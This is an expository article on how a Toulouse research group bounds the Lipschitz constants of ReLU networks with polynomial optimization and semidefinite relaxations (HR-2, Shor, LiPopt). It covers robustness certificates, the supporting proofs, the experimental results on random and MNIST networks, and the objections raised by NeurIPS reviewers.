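# Bounding the Lipschitz constants of neural networks with polynomial optimization: the work of the ANITI group in Toulouse

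## Lipschitz bounds, robustness certificates and the Toulouse group

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the smallest number L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. A proven upper bound on L for an image classifier guarantees that sufficiently small changes to a picture will not change its label, even if an attacker chooses them. Computing L exactly becomes infeasible quickly as networks grow, so researchers look for upper bounds that are close to the true value and feasible to compute. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), a group in Toulouse, obtained such bounds in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* using polynomial optimization, which means maximizing or minimizing a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints.

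### Networks and adversarial perturbations

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of hidden layers. Layer i takes the vector xᵢ₋₁ from the previous layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix Aᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and applies an activation function to each coordinate. In a ReLU network the activation function is max(0, x), so each unit either passes its value unchanged or outputs zero. After the last hidden layer, the network computes one score per label, each a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, and predicts the label with the highest score. One network in the group's experiments classifies handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. It has 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 500 units and ten scores. The analysis begins after training has fixed the weights.

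A small change to an input can make such classifiers mislabel it. *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, 2022) illustrates this with a standard example from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but changes the label to "gibbon" when someone adds a faint pattern. A small change chosen to alter the label is called an adversarial perturbation. Developers can train a network on such examples to defend against them, but *Sparse polynomial optimization with applications to deep networks* (Lasserre, Magron and Zhao, 2021) points out that most defences like this are supported only by experiments, and that attackers have defeated many of them. The alternative is a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's label for a given input.

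### Measuring the perturbation and the response

The meaning of "up to a stated size" depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in the L2 norm. A certificate for all perturbations of L-infinity size up to 0.1 therefore covers many images that an L2 certificate at 0.1 leaves out.

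For a function f on a convex set of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair x, y in the set. The norm sits on the right-hand side, so changing the norm changes L. Take a function that simply adds up 784 inputs, each with weight 0.01. Raising every input by ε raises the output by 7.84ε, and the constant for the L-infinity norm is 7.84. For the L2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 0.28. Smooth functions in general follow the same pattern: L is the largest value over the set of the gradient's *dual norm*, which is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives when L-infinity measures the perturbation, and the gradient's Euclidean length when L2 does. (ReLU has a kink at zero, so networks built from it need a more careful argument.)

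The difference is also large in practice. For one 784-input network, of a type the group studied after 2020, Chen reported an upper bound of 4.67 in the L2 norm and 108.84 in the L-infinity norm. Multiplying an L2 bound by √784 = 28 always gives a valid L-infinity bound, here about 131, so working directly in the L-infinity norm gave a tighter bound. According to Chen and colleagues, most certification problems in deep learning concern the L-infinity norm, but an earlier semidefinite method by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues covered only L2.

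The Lipschitz constant also depends on the set of inputs considered. The *global* constant is taken over all inputs, and a *local* one over a stated region, usually everything within ε of one input. A local constant never exceeds the global one and is often smaller. For example, ReLU has global constant 1, but its local constant on the negative numbers is 0 because it is flat there.

### The certification test

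Suppose the network gives the input x₀ the label r. For each rival label i, let f(x) be the score of i minus the score of r. This gap is negative at x₀, since r won. Within distance ε of x₀ the gap can rise by at most εL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f over that neighbourhood. So if

f(x₀) + εL < 0

for every rival, r still has the highest score everywhere within ε, and the label cannot change.

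Suppose, for illustration, that the closest rival trails by 0.9, so that f(x₀) = −0.9, and that L = 8. At ε = 0.1 the test gives −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, which is negative, so this rival cannot take over. At ε = 0.12 it gives −0.9 + 0.96 = +0.06, and there is no certificate. The threshold is 0.9/8 = 0.1125. Failing the test at 0.12 doesn't mean that an adversarial perturbation of that size exists, because the test assumes that f rises at the maximum rate L all the way from x₀, and in the real network it may rise more slowly. The test is therefore sound, meaning that a pass is a guarantee, but incomplete, meaning that a network can fail it and still be robust. Even a pass doesn't show that the network has classified the image correctly, since a wrong prediction can also be robust.

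For networks with several labels, the 2020 paper's test uses the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two scores. In the talk *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen (2021) derived a variant that bounds the two scores separately and uses the sum of their constants, L₁ + L₂. This is valid, but if the two scores rise and fall together, their difference varies much less than the sum allows. If the constants in the example were 5 and 6, the variant would give −0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = +0.2 and would no longer certify robustness at ε = 0.1.

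Computing a new local constant for each input gives the best certificates, but the ten-digit network has nine rival labels per image, so 10,000 test images would require 90,000 constants. A single bound for a network of this size could take Chen and colleagues' solver hours. They instead computed one constant for each pair of labels, over a region large enough to contain all the images and their neighbourhoods. This gives a larger L but needs only 45 computations, after which each certificate takes a line of arithmetic.

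### Why the bound must come from above

Nobody knows the exact L for a network of realistic size, so the test has to use an estimate, and the estimate must not be too low. An overestimate is safe because if f(x₀) + εL is negative with a number larger than the true L, it is also negative with the true L. An overestimate only reduces the largest ε that the test can certify. In the example, where the true L is 8, a proved bound of 9 lowers that limit from 0.1125 to 0.1. An estimate of 6 would raise it to 0.15, but the true L does not guarantee robustness for ε between 0.1125 and 0.15.

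Sampling produces this dangerous kind of error. The method is to pick many random inputs (the Toulouse group used 50,000), compute the dual norm of the gradient at each, and keep the largest value. This value is a lower bound on L, because the network may be steeper between the samples, and 50,000 points cover almost none of a 784-dimensional space. Sampling is still useful as a check. If a method returns an "upper bound" below the sampled value, it contains an error. A valid upper bound exceeds L by at most the difference between that bound and the sampled value.

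The easiest valid upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' norms. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the network cannot stretch such a difference by more than this product. Chen and colleagues call the bound extremely loose. For example, suppose a single input x feeds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but in the L-infinity norm the first layer has norm 1 and the output layer has norm 2, so the product is 2. The output layer doubles a change only when both hidden units change equally in the same direction, and here one can rise only while the other falls or stays at zero. The product ignores this interaction between layers. The error also compounds with depth. A chain of ten such blocks still computes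 |x|, with constant 1, but the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Polynomial optimization and relaxations

A better bound has to treat the layers jointly. Finding L then means maximizing the dual norm of the gradient over all inputs in the region. For ReLU networks, this is a polynomial optimization problem because polynomial equations and inequalities can express it. Such problems are hard in general. The feasible set may be curved or disconnected, and the objective may have many local peaks. A local search that stops at one of these peaks gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

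A *relaxation* avoids the difficulty by replacing the problem with an easier one that allows every solution of the original and more. Allowing more solutions can't lower a maximum, so the maximum of the relaxation is an upper bound on the original maximum. For a minimum, the relaxation gives a lower bound. The relaxations here are *semidefinite programs*, or SDPs. An SDP has a linear objective and linear constraints, and it also requires a symmetric matrix of unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. SDPs are convex, so any local optimum is also global, and standard solvers can find it numerically.

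Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem small enough to do by hand: minimize x₁x₂ over the unit disk, the points with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The answer is −1/2, at the point (1/√2, −1/√2) and at its mirror image (−1/√2, 1/√2). To relax the problem, replace every monomial with an unknown of its own: p for x₁, q for x₂, a for x₁², b for x₁x₂ and c for x₂². The objective becomes b and the disk becomes a + c ≤ 1, both linear. What has gone missing is the link between the unknowns, for instance that b ought to equal p times q. Part of that link survives in the requirement that the matrix with rows

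(1, p, q), (p, a, b), (q, b, c)

have no negative eigenvalues. Every real point of the disk passes, since its matrix is the vector (1, x₁, x₂) times its own transpose. Other choices pass too, such as p = q = 0, a = c = 1/2, b = −1/2, which corresponds to no single point: it is the average of the two minimizers.

How low can b go? A matrix without negative eigenvalues satisfies vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and v = (0, 1, 1) gives a + 2b + c ≥ 0. Together with a + c ≤ 1 this forces b ≥ −1/2. The relaxation has lost nothing, and its optimum is the true minimum. Chen showed the same result from the other side, as an identity:

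x₁x₂ + 1/2 = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ½ · (1 − x₁² − x₂²)

The first term on the right is a square and the second is non-negative on the disk, so x₁x₂ is never below −1/2 there. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out, without trusting the solver that found it. The relaxation searches for proofs of this form, built from sums of squares.

For problems of degree two, this first step is Shor's relaxation. Its bound is exact on the disk, but usually it isn't. In 2001 Jean-Bernard Lasserre, one of the paper's four coauthors, showed how to continue from it with a sequence of ever larger SDPs, the moment-SOS hierarchy, whose bounds converge to the true optimum under mild conditions. The SDPs soon become too large to solve in practice. LiPopt, an earlier method by Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher, had already bounded Lipschitz constants through polynomial optimization, using linear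 programs, which take less computation. The Toulouse group set out to get tighter bounds from SDPs while keeping the computation manageable.

### The people and the institute

Lasserre, an emeritus research director of the French national research agency CNRS, works at its Toulouse laboratory LAAS and holds a chair at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute. ANITI lists Victor Magron and Milan Korda, also at LAAS, as co-chairs. At the launch in September 2019, Lasserre (2019) already proposed in *Moments and Positive Polynomials for Machine Learning* to certify ReLU networks with the hierarchy, and called its scalability "still a scientific challenge". A year later, Bolte and Lasserre (2020) listed sharp certified bounds on Lipschitz constants among the institute's goals in optimization in *Optimization and Games for AI*.

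The remaining senior author, Edouard Pauwels, worked at the computer science laboratory IRIT. Tong Chen, the first author, did a large part of the work as a master's intern at IRT Saint-Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse. Chen began a doctorate with the chair in October 2019, under Lasserre, Magron and Pauwels, and defended it on 2 December 2022. ANITI funded the 2020 paper through the French state's "Investing for the Future" programme. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research also supported Pauwels. Magron also had support from French and European grants and from a research programme with EDF, Thales, Orange and Criteo.

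Chen and colleagues stated that their aim was certification in transport. They expected vehicles and other transport systems to contain more and more trained components, and they regarded numerical certificates as a necessary step toward verifying such systems. Lasserre and colleagues described certifying whole systems as a medium-term goal and proposed to start with robustness margins for single AI components, treated purely as maps from inputs to outputs.

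ANITI began in 2019, won the French state's "IA Cluster" label in May 2024 and launched the cluster in July 2025, with Airbus, Thales and Safran among its industrial supporters, according to ANITI (2025). Its programme now centres on trustworthy AI and aims to make the decisions of AI systems explainable, fair, reliable and robust enough for high-risk sectors such as transport, industry and the environment.

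## What is proved: from a ReLU network to a valid upper bound

### Writing ReLU and its derivative as polynomials

Neither ReLU nor its derivative is a polynomial, but a few polynomial conditions determine each of them. For ReLU, y = max(0, x) holds exactly when

y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ x, y ≥ 0.

The equation leaves two options, y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities select the larger. The derivative is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, and its conditions are

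v(v − 1) = 0, (v − 1/2)x ≥ 0.

Here the equation forces v to be 0 or 1. If x is positive, the inequality requires v ≥ 1/2, so v = 1, and if x is negative, v = 0. At x = 0, where ReLU has its kink, both values satisfy the conditions. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had already used the first encoding to certify networks in 2018, and Chen and colleagues introduced the second.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = cᵀReLU(Ax + b). The vector c holds the output weights or, for a certificate, the difference between the weights of two labels. Its Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm, within ε of an input x̄, leads to this problem:

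maximize tᵀAᵀdiag(u)c

subject to, for every hidden unit j: uⱼ(uⱼ − 1) = 0 and (uⱼ − 1/2)(Ax + b)ⱼ ≥ 0,

and, for every input i: tᵢ² ≤ 1 and (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² ≤ ε².

The objective is easiest to read from the right. Each uⱼ is the derivative of one ReLU, so diag(u)c keeps the output weights of the active units and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying by Aᵀ gives the gradient of f. If each tᵢ is +1 or −1 to match the sign of the corresponding partial derivative, the product of t with the gradient is the sum of the partial derivatives' absolute values, which is the dual norm for L-infinity. The input x doesn't appear in the objective, but it determines which units can be active at the same time.

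### What LiPopt leaves out

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, maximize the same objective, but they drop x and let each u range freely over [0, 1]. This covers any differentiable activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ELU or softplus. Their theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not differentiable at 0. For a local constant, they narrow the interval of each u where the region permits, but the u's still vary independently within their intervals.

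LiPopt then bounds the maximum with a theorem of Jean-Louis Krivine. After rescaling so that every variable lies in [0, 1], it searches for a number λ such that λ minus the objective is a sum of products of the variables and of one minus the variables, all with nonnegative coefficients. Such a sum can't be negative, so λ is an upper bound. For the objective t(u₁ + u₂), with s = (t + 1)/2, one such identity is

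2 − t(u₁ + u₂) = (1 − u₁) + 2u₁(1 − s) + (1 − u₂) + 2u₂(1 − s),

which proves the bound 2. Finding the best λ means matching coefficients, which is a linear program. Allowing longer products tightens the bound, and the maximum length is the 3 or 4 in LipOpt-3 and LipOpt-4. The number of products grows quickly, though. For a digit classifier with 100 hidden units, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3, before they exploit missing connections to reduce the number. And however high the degree, the bound can't fall below the maximum of the problem with free u.

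### Lemma 1: why the kinks do no harm

The formula for the gradient comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. At a kink there is no derivative to multiply, and the rule can fail badly even when kinks are rare. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that maps x to the pair (x, x) and then takes the maximum of the two entries. The result is x, so the slope is 1. The function max(y₁, y₂) has a derivative everywhere except on the line y₁ = y₂. Suppose we assign it the derivative (0, 0) there. The pair (x, x) always lies on that line, so the chain rule multiplies (0, 0) by (1, 1) and returns slope 0 at every x. The resulting bound of 0 is below the function's true Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is not a valid upper bound.

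Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, worked out which substitutes for a derivative are safe. Let D assign to each point a nonempty, closed and bounded set of vectors, with no sudden jumps in the limit (technically, D has a closed graph). D is a *conservative field* for f if, along every absolutely continuous path γ,

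d/dt f(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)), at almost every time t.

So D may contain several vectors at a point, but almost everywhere along any path, they must all give the rate at which f changes. The assignment (0, 0) fails this test because the maximum changes at rate 1 along the line y₁ = y₂, while (0, 0) gives rate 0.

The proof of Lemma 1 takes three steps. First, the interval [0, 1] at the kink, together with the ordinary derivative elsewhere, is a conservative field for ReLU. A conservative field stays conservative when it is shrunk, as long as its graph stays closed, so the pair {0, 1} works too. Second, Bolte and Pauwels show that multiplying conservative fields layer by layer gives a conservative field for the whole network, which justifies the formal chain rule. Third, for any two inputs x and y in a convex region, the segment between them stays in the region, and the output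 changes by the integral of its rate of change along the segment. At almost every point, that rate is v · (y − x), which is at most the dual norm of v times ‖y − x‖. The change in the output is therefore at most ‖y − x‖ times the largest dual norm in the region. The optimal value of the polynomial problem is this largest dual norm, so it is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The area chair who handled Chen and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS thought most readers would find conservative fields opaque, and offered a more elementary proof. It uses the Clarke subdifferential, a standard generalized derivative consisting of all limits of nearby gradients and their convex combinations. A norm reaches its maximum over such a set at a corner, and every corner is a limit of true gradients. So it is enough to search the points where the network is differentiable, and the choice of derivative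 at the kinks does not matter.

Chen and colleagues printed this argument in their appendix and accepted it for ReLU networks, because each ReLU takes a single number as input. If that number stays at zero along part of a path, it isn't changing there, so any slope assigned to the ReLU is multiplied by zero. They disputed that the argument extends to other networks. Max pooling, a common layer that outputs the largest of several inputs, has kinks like those of max(y₁, y₂), where the choice of slope matters.

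### Moment matrices and HR-2

The maximization in Lemma 1 is still hard, so the next step is to relax it as in the unit disk example. The relaxation replaces each monomial, such as x₁x₂, with an unknown, written ⟨x₁x₂⟩. The moment matrix of order d has one row and one column for each monomial of degree up to d, and each entry is the unknown for the product of its row and column monomials. With n variables, the matrix has (n+d choose d) rows. A constraint g ≥ 0 becomes the requirement that ⟨gq²⟩ ≥ 0 for every polynomial q up to a certain degree, which is again a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. The relaxation of order 1 is Shor's relaxation.

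In the Toulouse group's digit network, x and t have 784 variables each and u has 500. Introducing variables for z = Ax + b adds another 500, for a total of 2,568. The first-order matrix has 2,569 rows, and the second-order matrix has 3.3 million.

When a problem's variables can be divided into small groups so that each constraint and each term of the objective involves only one group, a sparse version of the hierarchy uses a separate small matrix for each group. If the groups also overlap in a suitable order, the bounds still converge. The network problem fits this pattern except for the condition (uⱼ − 1/2)(Ax + b)ⱼ ≥ 0, which ties uⱼ to every input. A group containing uⱼ and all 784 inputs needs a second-order matrix of 309,291 rows.

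HR-2 deals with this by treating the dense part more coarsely. With z as a variable, the sign condition becomes (uⱼ − 1/2)zⱼ ≥ 0 and involves only two variables. The groups are then {xᵢ, tᵢ} for each input and {uⱼ, zⱼ} for each hidden unit, as Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, set out in full. Each group gets a second-order moment matrix with only 6 rows, along with second-order versions of its own constraints. The dense link z = Ax + b gets just two conditions per hidden unit:

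⟨zⱼ − (Ax + b)ⱼ⟩ = 0 and ⟨(zⱼ − (Ax + b)ⱼ)²⟩ = 0.

Expanding the square gives products of every pair of inputs, and the objective contains products tᵢuⱼ. None of these products fits inside a group, so HR-2 also includes one first-order matrix over all the variables. For the digit network, HR-2 has one matrix of 2,569 rows and 1,284 matrices of 6 rows.

Every real input of the network still satisfies these conditions, so the maximum of HR-2 is a valid upper bound. One reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper at first doubted this, then withdrew the objection for the same reason. HR-2 includes all of Shor's conditions, so its bound is never worse than Shor's. Chen and colleagues place HR-2 between the first and second steps of Lasserre's hierarchy. HR-1 uses only first-order conditions on the groups, and for one hidden layer it is the same as Shor's relaxation.

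### Deeper networks

Each hidden layer adds a diagonal matrix of derivatives to the objective, so a network with m hidden layers has an objective of degree m + 1. A deeper network also requires encoding the ReLU itself, because the signs in the second layer depend on the outputs of the first. With two hidden layers, the objective contains cubic terms t·u·w, where u and w are derivatives from the first and second layers. A first-order matrix contains only products of up to two variables.

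The obvious fix is to introduce a new variable for every product uw. Two layers of 100 units would need 10,000 of them, and the first-order matrix would then be too large for any SDP solver, according to Chen and colleagues. They instead take a small piece of the second-order matrix for each cubic term, with rows

(1, ⟨t⟩, ⟨uw⟩), (⟨t⟩, ⟨t²⟩, ⟨tuw⟩), (⟨uw⟩, ⟨tuw⟩, ⟨u²w²⟩),

and require that it have no negative eigenvalues. The cubic unknown ⟨tuw⟩ now sits in a matrix with quantities that the rest of the problem controls. (Since u and w are 0 or 1, u²w² equals uw, and imposing this keeps the cubic unknown bounded.) A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units needs 16,000 of these 3 × 3 matrices. A variant groups them into ten matrices of 81 rows. Real inputs satisfy the new conditions as well, so the bound remains valid, but nothing limits how loose it becomes with each layer.

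### A network small enough to solve by hand

The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) on the interval [−R, R], with R > 1, is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The objective is t(u₁ + u₂). The first unit is active only for x above 1 and the second only for x below −1, so u₁ and u₂ are never both 1, and the polynomial problem has maximum 1, the correct value. If the derivatives are left free, u₁ and u₂ can both be 1, and the maximum is 2, the same as the product of the layers' norms.

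To compute the relaxations, let s = u₁ + u₂ and d = u₁ − u₂. Since each u satisfies u² = u,

⟨s²⟩ + ⟨d²⟩ = 2⟨s⟩.

The moment matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which gives three inequalities of Cauchy–Schwarz type: ⟨ts⟩² ≤ ⟨s²⟩, ⟨s⟩² ≤ ⟨s²⟩ and ⟨dx⟩² ≤ R²⟨d²⟩. The remaining constraints are the sign conditions, where Shor's relaxation and HR-2 differ.

Shor's relaxation imposes only ⟨(u₁ − 1/2)(x − 1)⟩ ≥ 0 and the matching condition for u₂. Adding these inequalities gives ⟨s⟩ ≤ 1 + ⟨dx⟩ ≤ 1 + R√⟨d²⟩. The identity for ⟨s²⟩ also gives ⟨s⟩ ≤ 1 + √(1 − ⟨d²⟩). The two upper limits on ⟨s⟩ are equal at ⟨d²⟩ = 1/(1 + R²), where ⟨s²⟩ is largest, and the resulting bound is 1 + R/√(1 + R²).

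HR-2 can also multiply the sign condition by squares. Multiplying (u₁ − 1/2)z₁ ≥ 0 by u₁² and using u₁² = u₁ leaves ⟨u₁z₁⟩ ≥ 0, that is, ⟨u₁x⟩ ≥ ⟨u₁⟩. Together with the same step for the second unit this gives ⟨s⟩ ≤ ⟨dx⟩, without the extra 1. Then ⟨d²⟩ ≥ ⟨s⟩²/R², so

⟨s⟩² ≤ ⟨s²⟩ ≤ 2⟨s⟩ − ⟨s⟩²/R²,

and therefore ⟨s⟩ ≤ 2R²/(1 + R²). Substituting this back gives the same limit for √⟨s²⟩ and hence for the objective. Explicit solutions attain both bounds.

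| Method | Value | R = 2 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HR-2 | 2R²/(1 + R²) | 1.600 | 1.980 |
| Shor | 1 + R/√(1 + R²) | 1.894 | 1.995 |
| Free derivatives | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The solution that attains 1.6 at R = 2 shows where HR-2 loses information. Its first-order matrix is the average of the matrices for two impossible points, x = 2 with u = (1.2, 0.4) and x = −2 with u = (0.4, 1.2). Neither point has derivatives equal to 0 or 1, but the averages satisfy the required equality ⟨u₁²⟩ = ⟨u₁⟩, since both are 0.8.

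The second-order conditions on {u₁, z₁} don't rule this out, because another distribution, with weight 0.8 on (u₁, z₁) = (1, 0) and weight 0.2 on (0, −5), has the same first-order averages. Both pairs obey the encoding, so this distribution satisfies the conditions of every order, and HR-3, HR-4 and so on also return 1.6. Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that raising the order eventually recovers the exact link z = Ax + b. The argument assumes that, in the limit, all the groups come from a single distribution, which is not the case here. The full hierarchy does converge to 1.

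Both relaxations approach 2 as R grows. The exact encoding of the derivative improves the bound on this network very little at R = 10, the radius that Chen and colleagues use in place of the whole input space, but it improves local bounds more.

### Valid, but not always tight

Removing the biases from the example gives f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0 both units are at their kinks, so the encoding allows u₁ = u₂ = 1. The optimal value of the polynomial problem is therefore 2, and no relaxation of it, at any order, can give a smaller bound.

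This is consistent with Lemma 1, which guarantees only that the value is at least the Lipschitz constant. A conservative field can contain vectors that are far from the gradient at every nearby point. For example, Bolte and Pauwels give a field that contains the number 2 at one point but is conservative for every constant function. A reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues wrote approvingly that the polynomial problem's value "exactly equals" the Lipschitz constant, but this network is a counterexample. The polynomial problem does describe each ReLU's generalized derivative exactly. In the 2021 slides, Chen and colleagues write the result as an inequality.

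Using tiny biases of −δ, rather than −1, would bring the optimal value of the polynomial problem back to 1. It wouldn't help the relaxations much, because the network would then be a rescaled copy of the earlier example, with R/δ in place of R, and HR-2 would return almost 2.

### No guarantee at a fixed order, and no exact arithmetic

The area chair also asked whether the heuristic could have an approximation guarantee, meaning a proof that its bound is never more than some factor times the true constant. Chen and colleagues do not prove such a guarantee. Latorre and colleagues cite a constant-factor guarantee for Shor's relaxation with one hidden layer, but it compares the bound with the maximum over free derivatives, which can itself exceed the true constant.

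Convergence of the full hierarchy doesn't fill this gap, since even order 2 is out of reach for the digit network. Low orders can also give poor bounds on very simple problems. Henrion, Le Franc and Magron (2024), in *Slow convergence of the moment-SOS hierarchy for an elementary polynomial optimization problem*, minimize x subject to 1 − x² ≥ 0 and x + (1 − ε)x² ≥ 0. For any ε between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0. With ε at about 0.0001, the first three orders return −1.00, −0.99 and −0.82, and the fourth is still slightly below zero. Smaller ε requires higher orders. Henrion and colleagues add that almost nothing is known about how fast the hierarchy converges at small orders, which are the only ones anybody can compute for a network.

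The proof applies to the exact maximum of the SDP. Most SDP solvers, including MOSEK, which the Toulouse group used, work in double-precision floating point and satisfy the constraints only up to a small tolerance, so the computed value could lie slightly below the true maximum. In a different application, bounding the rounding errors of computer programs, Magron and Wang describe sum-of-squares bounds that the proof assistant Coq can check formally. The 2020 method has no such check, so its bounds are rigorous only up to the solver's numerical error.

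## What the experiments on ReLU networks found

No theorem limits how far HR-2's bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so its accuracy has to be measured experimentally. In February 2020, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues reported the first experiments in a preprint, *Polynomial Optimization for Bounding Lipschitz Constants of Deep Networks*, and the NeurIPS paper added more later that year.

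All the experiments use the L-infinity norm and ran on a laptop with a four-core processor and 8 GB of memory. The reported times include solving the problem but not building it. For numerical reasons, a "global" bound covers only inputs within 10 of the origin in every coordinate. A local bound covers inputs within 0.1 of a given point unless stated otherwise. The sampled lower bound described earlier serves as a check.

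### Random networks

The group used LiPopt's code to generate networks with random weights, ten for each setting. Networks in the main series have 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 units, written (80, 80). A sparsity parameter controls how many connections they have, and ranges from 10 (very few connections) to 80 (every input feeds every unit).

For a fully connected (80, 80) network, HR-2 gave a bound of 2.68 in 9.8 seconds. LiPopt-3 gave 4.68 in 71 seconds, LiPopt-4 ran out of memory, and sampling gave 1.86. The true constant therefore lies between 1.86 and 2.68, so HR-2 is at most 44% too high and LiPopt-3 is at least 75% too high. (The caption attributes these numbers to a single random network, but the plots over ten networks follow the same pattern.)

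The preprint listed 415 seconds for LiPopt-3 beside the same HR-2 result. For the published comparison, Chen and colleagues turned off "crossover", a step in the linear programming solver that refines the solution but isn't needed for a bound. This probably explains much of the difference in running time, and it makes the comparison fairer to LiPopt.

On very sparse networks, however, LiPopt-3 gives slightly lower bounds than HR-2 at sparsity 10 and 20, and it is faster at 10. LiPopt uses the missing connections to shrink its linear programs, so it loses this advantage as the network becomes denser.

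Shor's relaxation, the SDP that needs the least computation, gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 on these networks in less time. HR-2 was clearly tighter only for local bounds on the denser networks, where it took about five times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity of the global bounds to the small size of the networks. The size of the region may also matter, since in the two-unit example solved by hand earlier, the two bounds nearly coincided at radius 10 but not at radius 2.

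The results are more mixed with two hidden layers. LiPopt-3 beat HR-2 on the smallest networks, which had 10 inputs and two layers of 10 units. On larger networks, with up to 40 inputs and layers of 40 and 10, both HR-1 and HR-2 gave tighter bounds than LiPopt-3 once the sparsity parameter exceeded 10, but they were slower. Magron and Wang describe HR-1 on the largest of these networks as a trade-off between LiPopt-3 and LiPopt-4. LiPopt-4 can be very slow. In one of the preprint's settings, with 20 inputs and layers of 20 and 10, it took 1,261 seconds to reach a bound of 0.41, while HR-2 reached 0.42 in under a second.

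### The trained digit network

The largest test used the network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, which Raghunathan and colleagues had trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The bounds below are for the score of a single label.

| | HR-2 | Shor | LiPopt-3 | Sampling (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.56 | 17.85 | out of memory | 9.69 |
| Solver time | 12,246 s | 2,869 s | – | – |
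| Local | 12.70 | 16.07 | out of memory | 8.20 |
| Solver time | 20,596 s | 4,217 s | – | – |

HR-2's global bound is 18% lower than Shor's and its local bound is 21% lower, but they take four to five times as long to compute. The true global constant is at least 9.69, so HR-2's bound of 14.56 is at most 50% too high. Since the constant can't exceed 14.56, Shor's bound is at least 23% too high.

LiPopt failed here on a fully connected network of this size, on a machine with 8 GB, but Latorre and colleagues had run it on other networks trained on MNIST.

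### Certifying many inputs with one constant

Each local bound took more than five hours, so the group could not compute a new one for every image. Instead, they used one large region for all the inputs, since a Lipschitz bound for a region also holds for every smaller region inside it.

They first tried this on a synthetic task with two classes. The training data were 20,000 points in 80 dimensions, half near a sphere of radius 1 and half near a sphere of radius 2. They trained an (80, 80) network to tell the classes apart and bounded its Lipschitz constant over the box where every coordinate lies between −3 and 3. They then drew a million random points with coordinates between −2.9 and 2.9. For ε up to 0.1, the neighbourhood of each point stays inside the larger box, so they only had to check that the size of the network's output at each point exceeded εL.

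For the digits, 45 constants cover all 90 ordered pairs of labels, because reversing a pair only changes the sign of the score gap. The group computed these constants over the box from −2 to 2, and they range from 7.36 to 10.23. At ε = 0.1, the winning score must therefore lead each rival by between 0.74 and 1.02, depending on the pair. One local bound took 20,596 seconds. At that rate, 45 constants would take about eleven days, and treating each test image separately would take nearly 59 years.

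| ε | Synthetic task, HR-2 | Synthetic task, LiPopt-3 | MNIST test images, HR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.51% | 69.03% | 98.80% |
| 0.02 | 75.02% | 37.84% | 97.24% |
| 0.05 | 37.22% | 0% | 90.18% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 0% | 67.63% |

In the synthetic test, the certified share depends only on the product εL. LiPopt-3 certifies the same share at ε = 0.01 as HR-2 does at roughly 0.025, and the same share at 0.02 as HR-2 does at roughly 0.05. So LiPopt-3's constant must have been about 2.5 times as large as HR-2's, and HR-2 could certify perturbations about 2.5 times as large.

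The experiment compares two bounds, and its percentages are weak evidence of how robust the network is on its own data. If the million points were spread evenly over the box, their typical distance from the origin was about 15, far from both spheres.

The MNIST test uses real images. At ε = 0.1, Chen and colleagues compare their 67% with 65% for Grad-cert, an earlier certificate by Raghunathan and colleagues, and credit the small gain to their exact encoding of the ReLU derivative. Their count includes any image whose predicted label cannot change, even if the prediction is wrong, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. However, they used a larger box than necessary. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a box from −0.1 to 1.1 would have been enough, and the true Lipschitz constants over it can't be larger than those over the box they used.

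### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Chen and colleagues mostly liked the encoding but disagreed about whether the method was useful. One wrote that it "can only be applied to small networks" and that all the simulations had at most one hidden layer. Another wanted the bounds applied to a task such as certifying robustness, and objected that HR-2 took much longer than Shor to get its better bound on the digit network. This reviewer found the authors' reply unconvincing and lowered the score from 4 to 3. A third lowered theirs from 8 to 7 because the paper lacked such an application.

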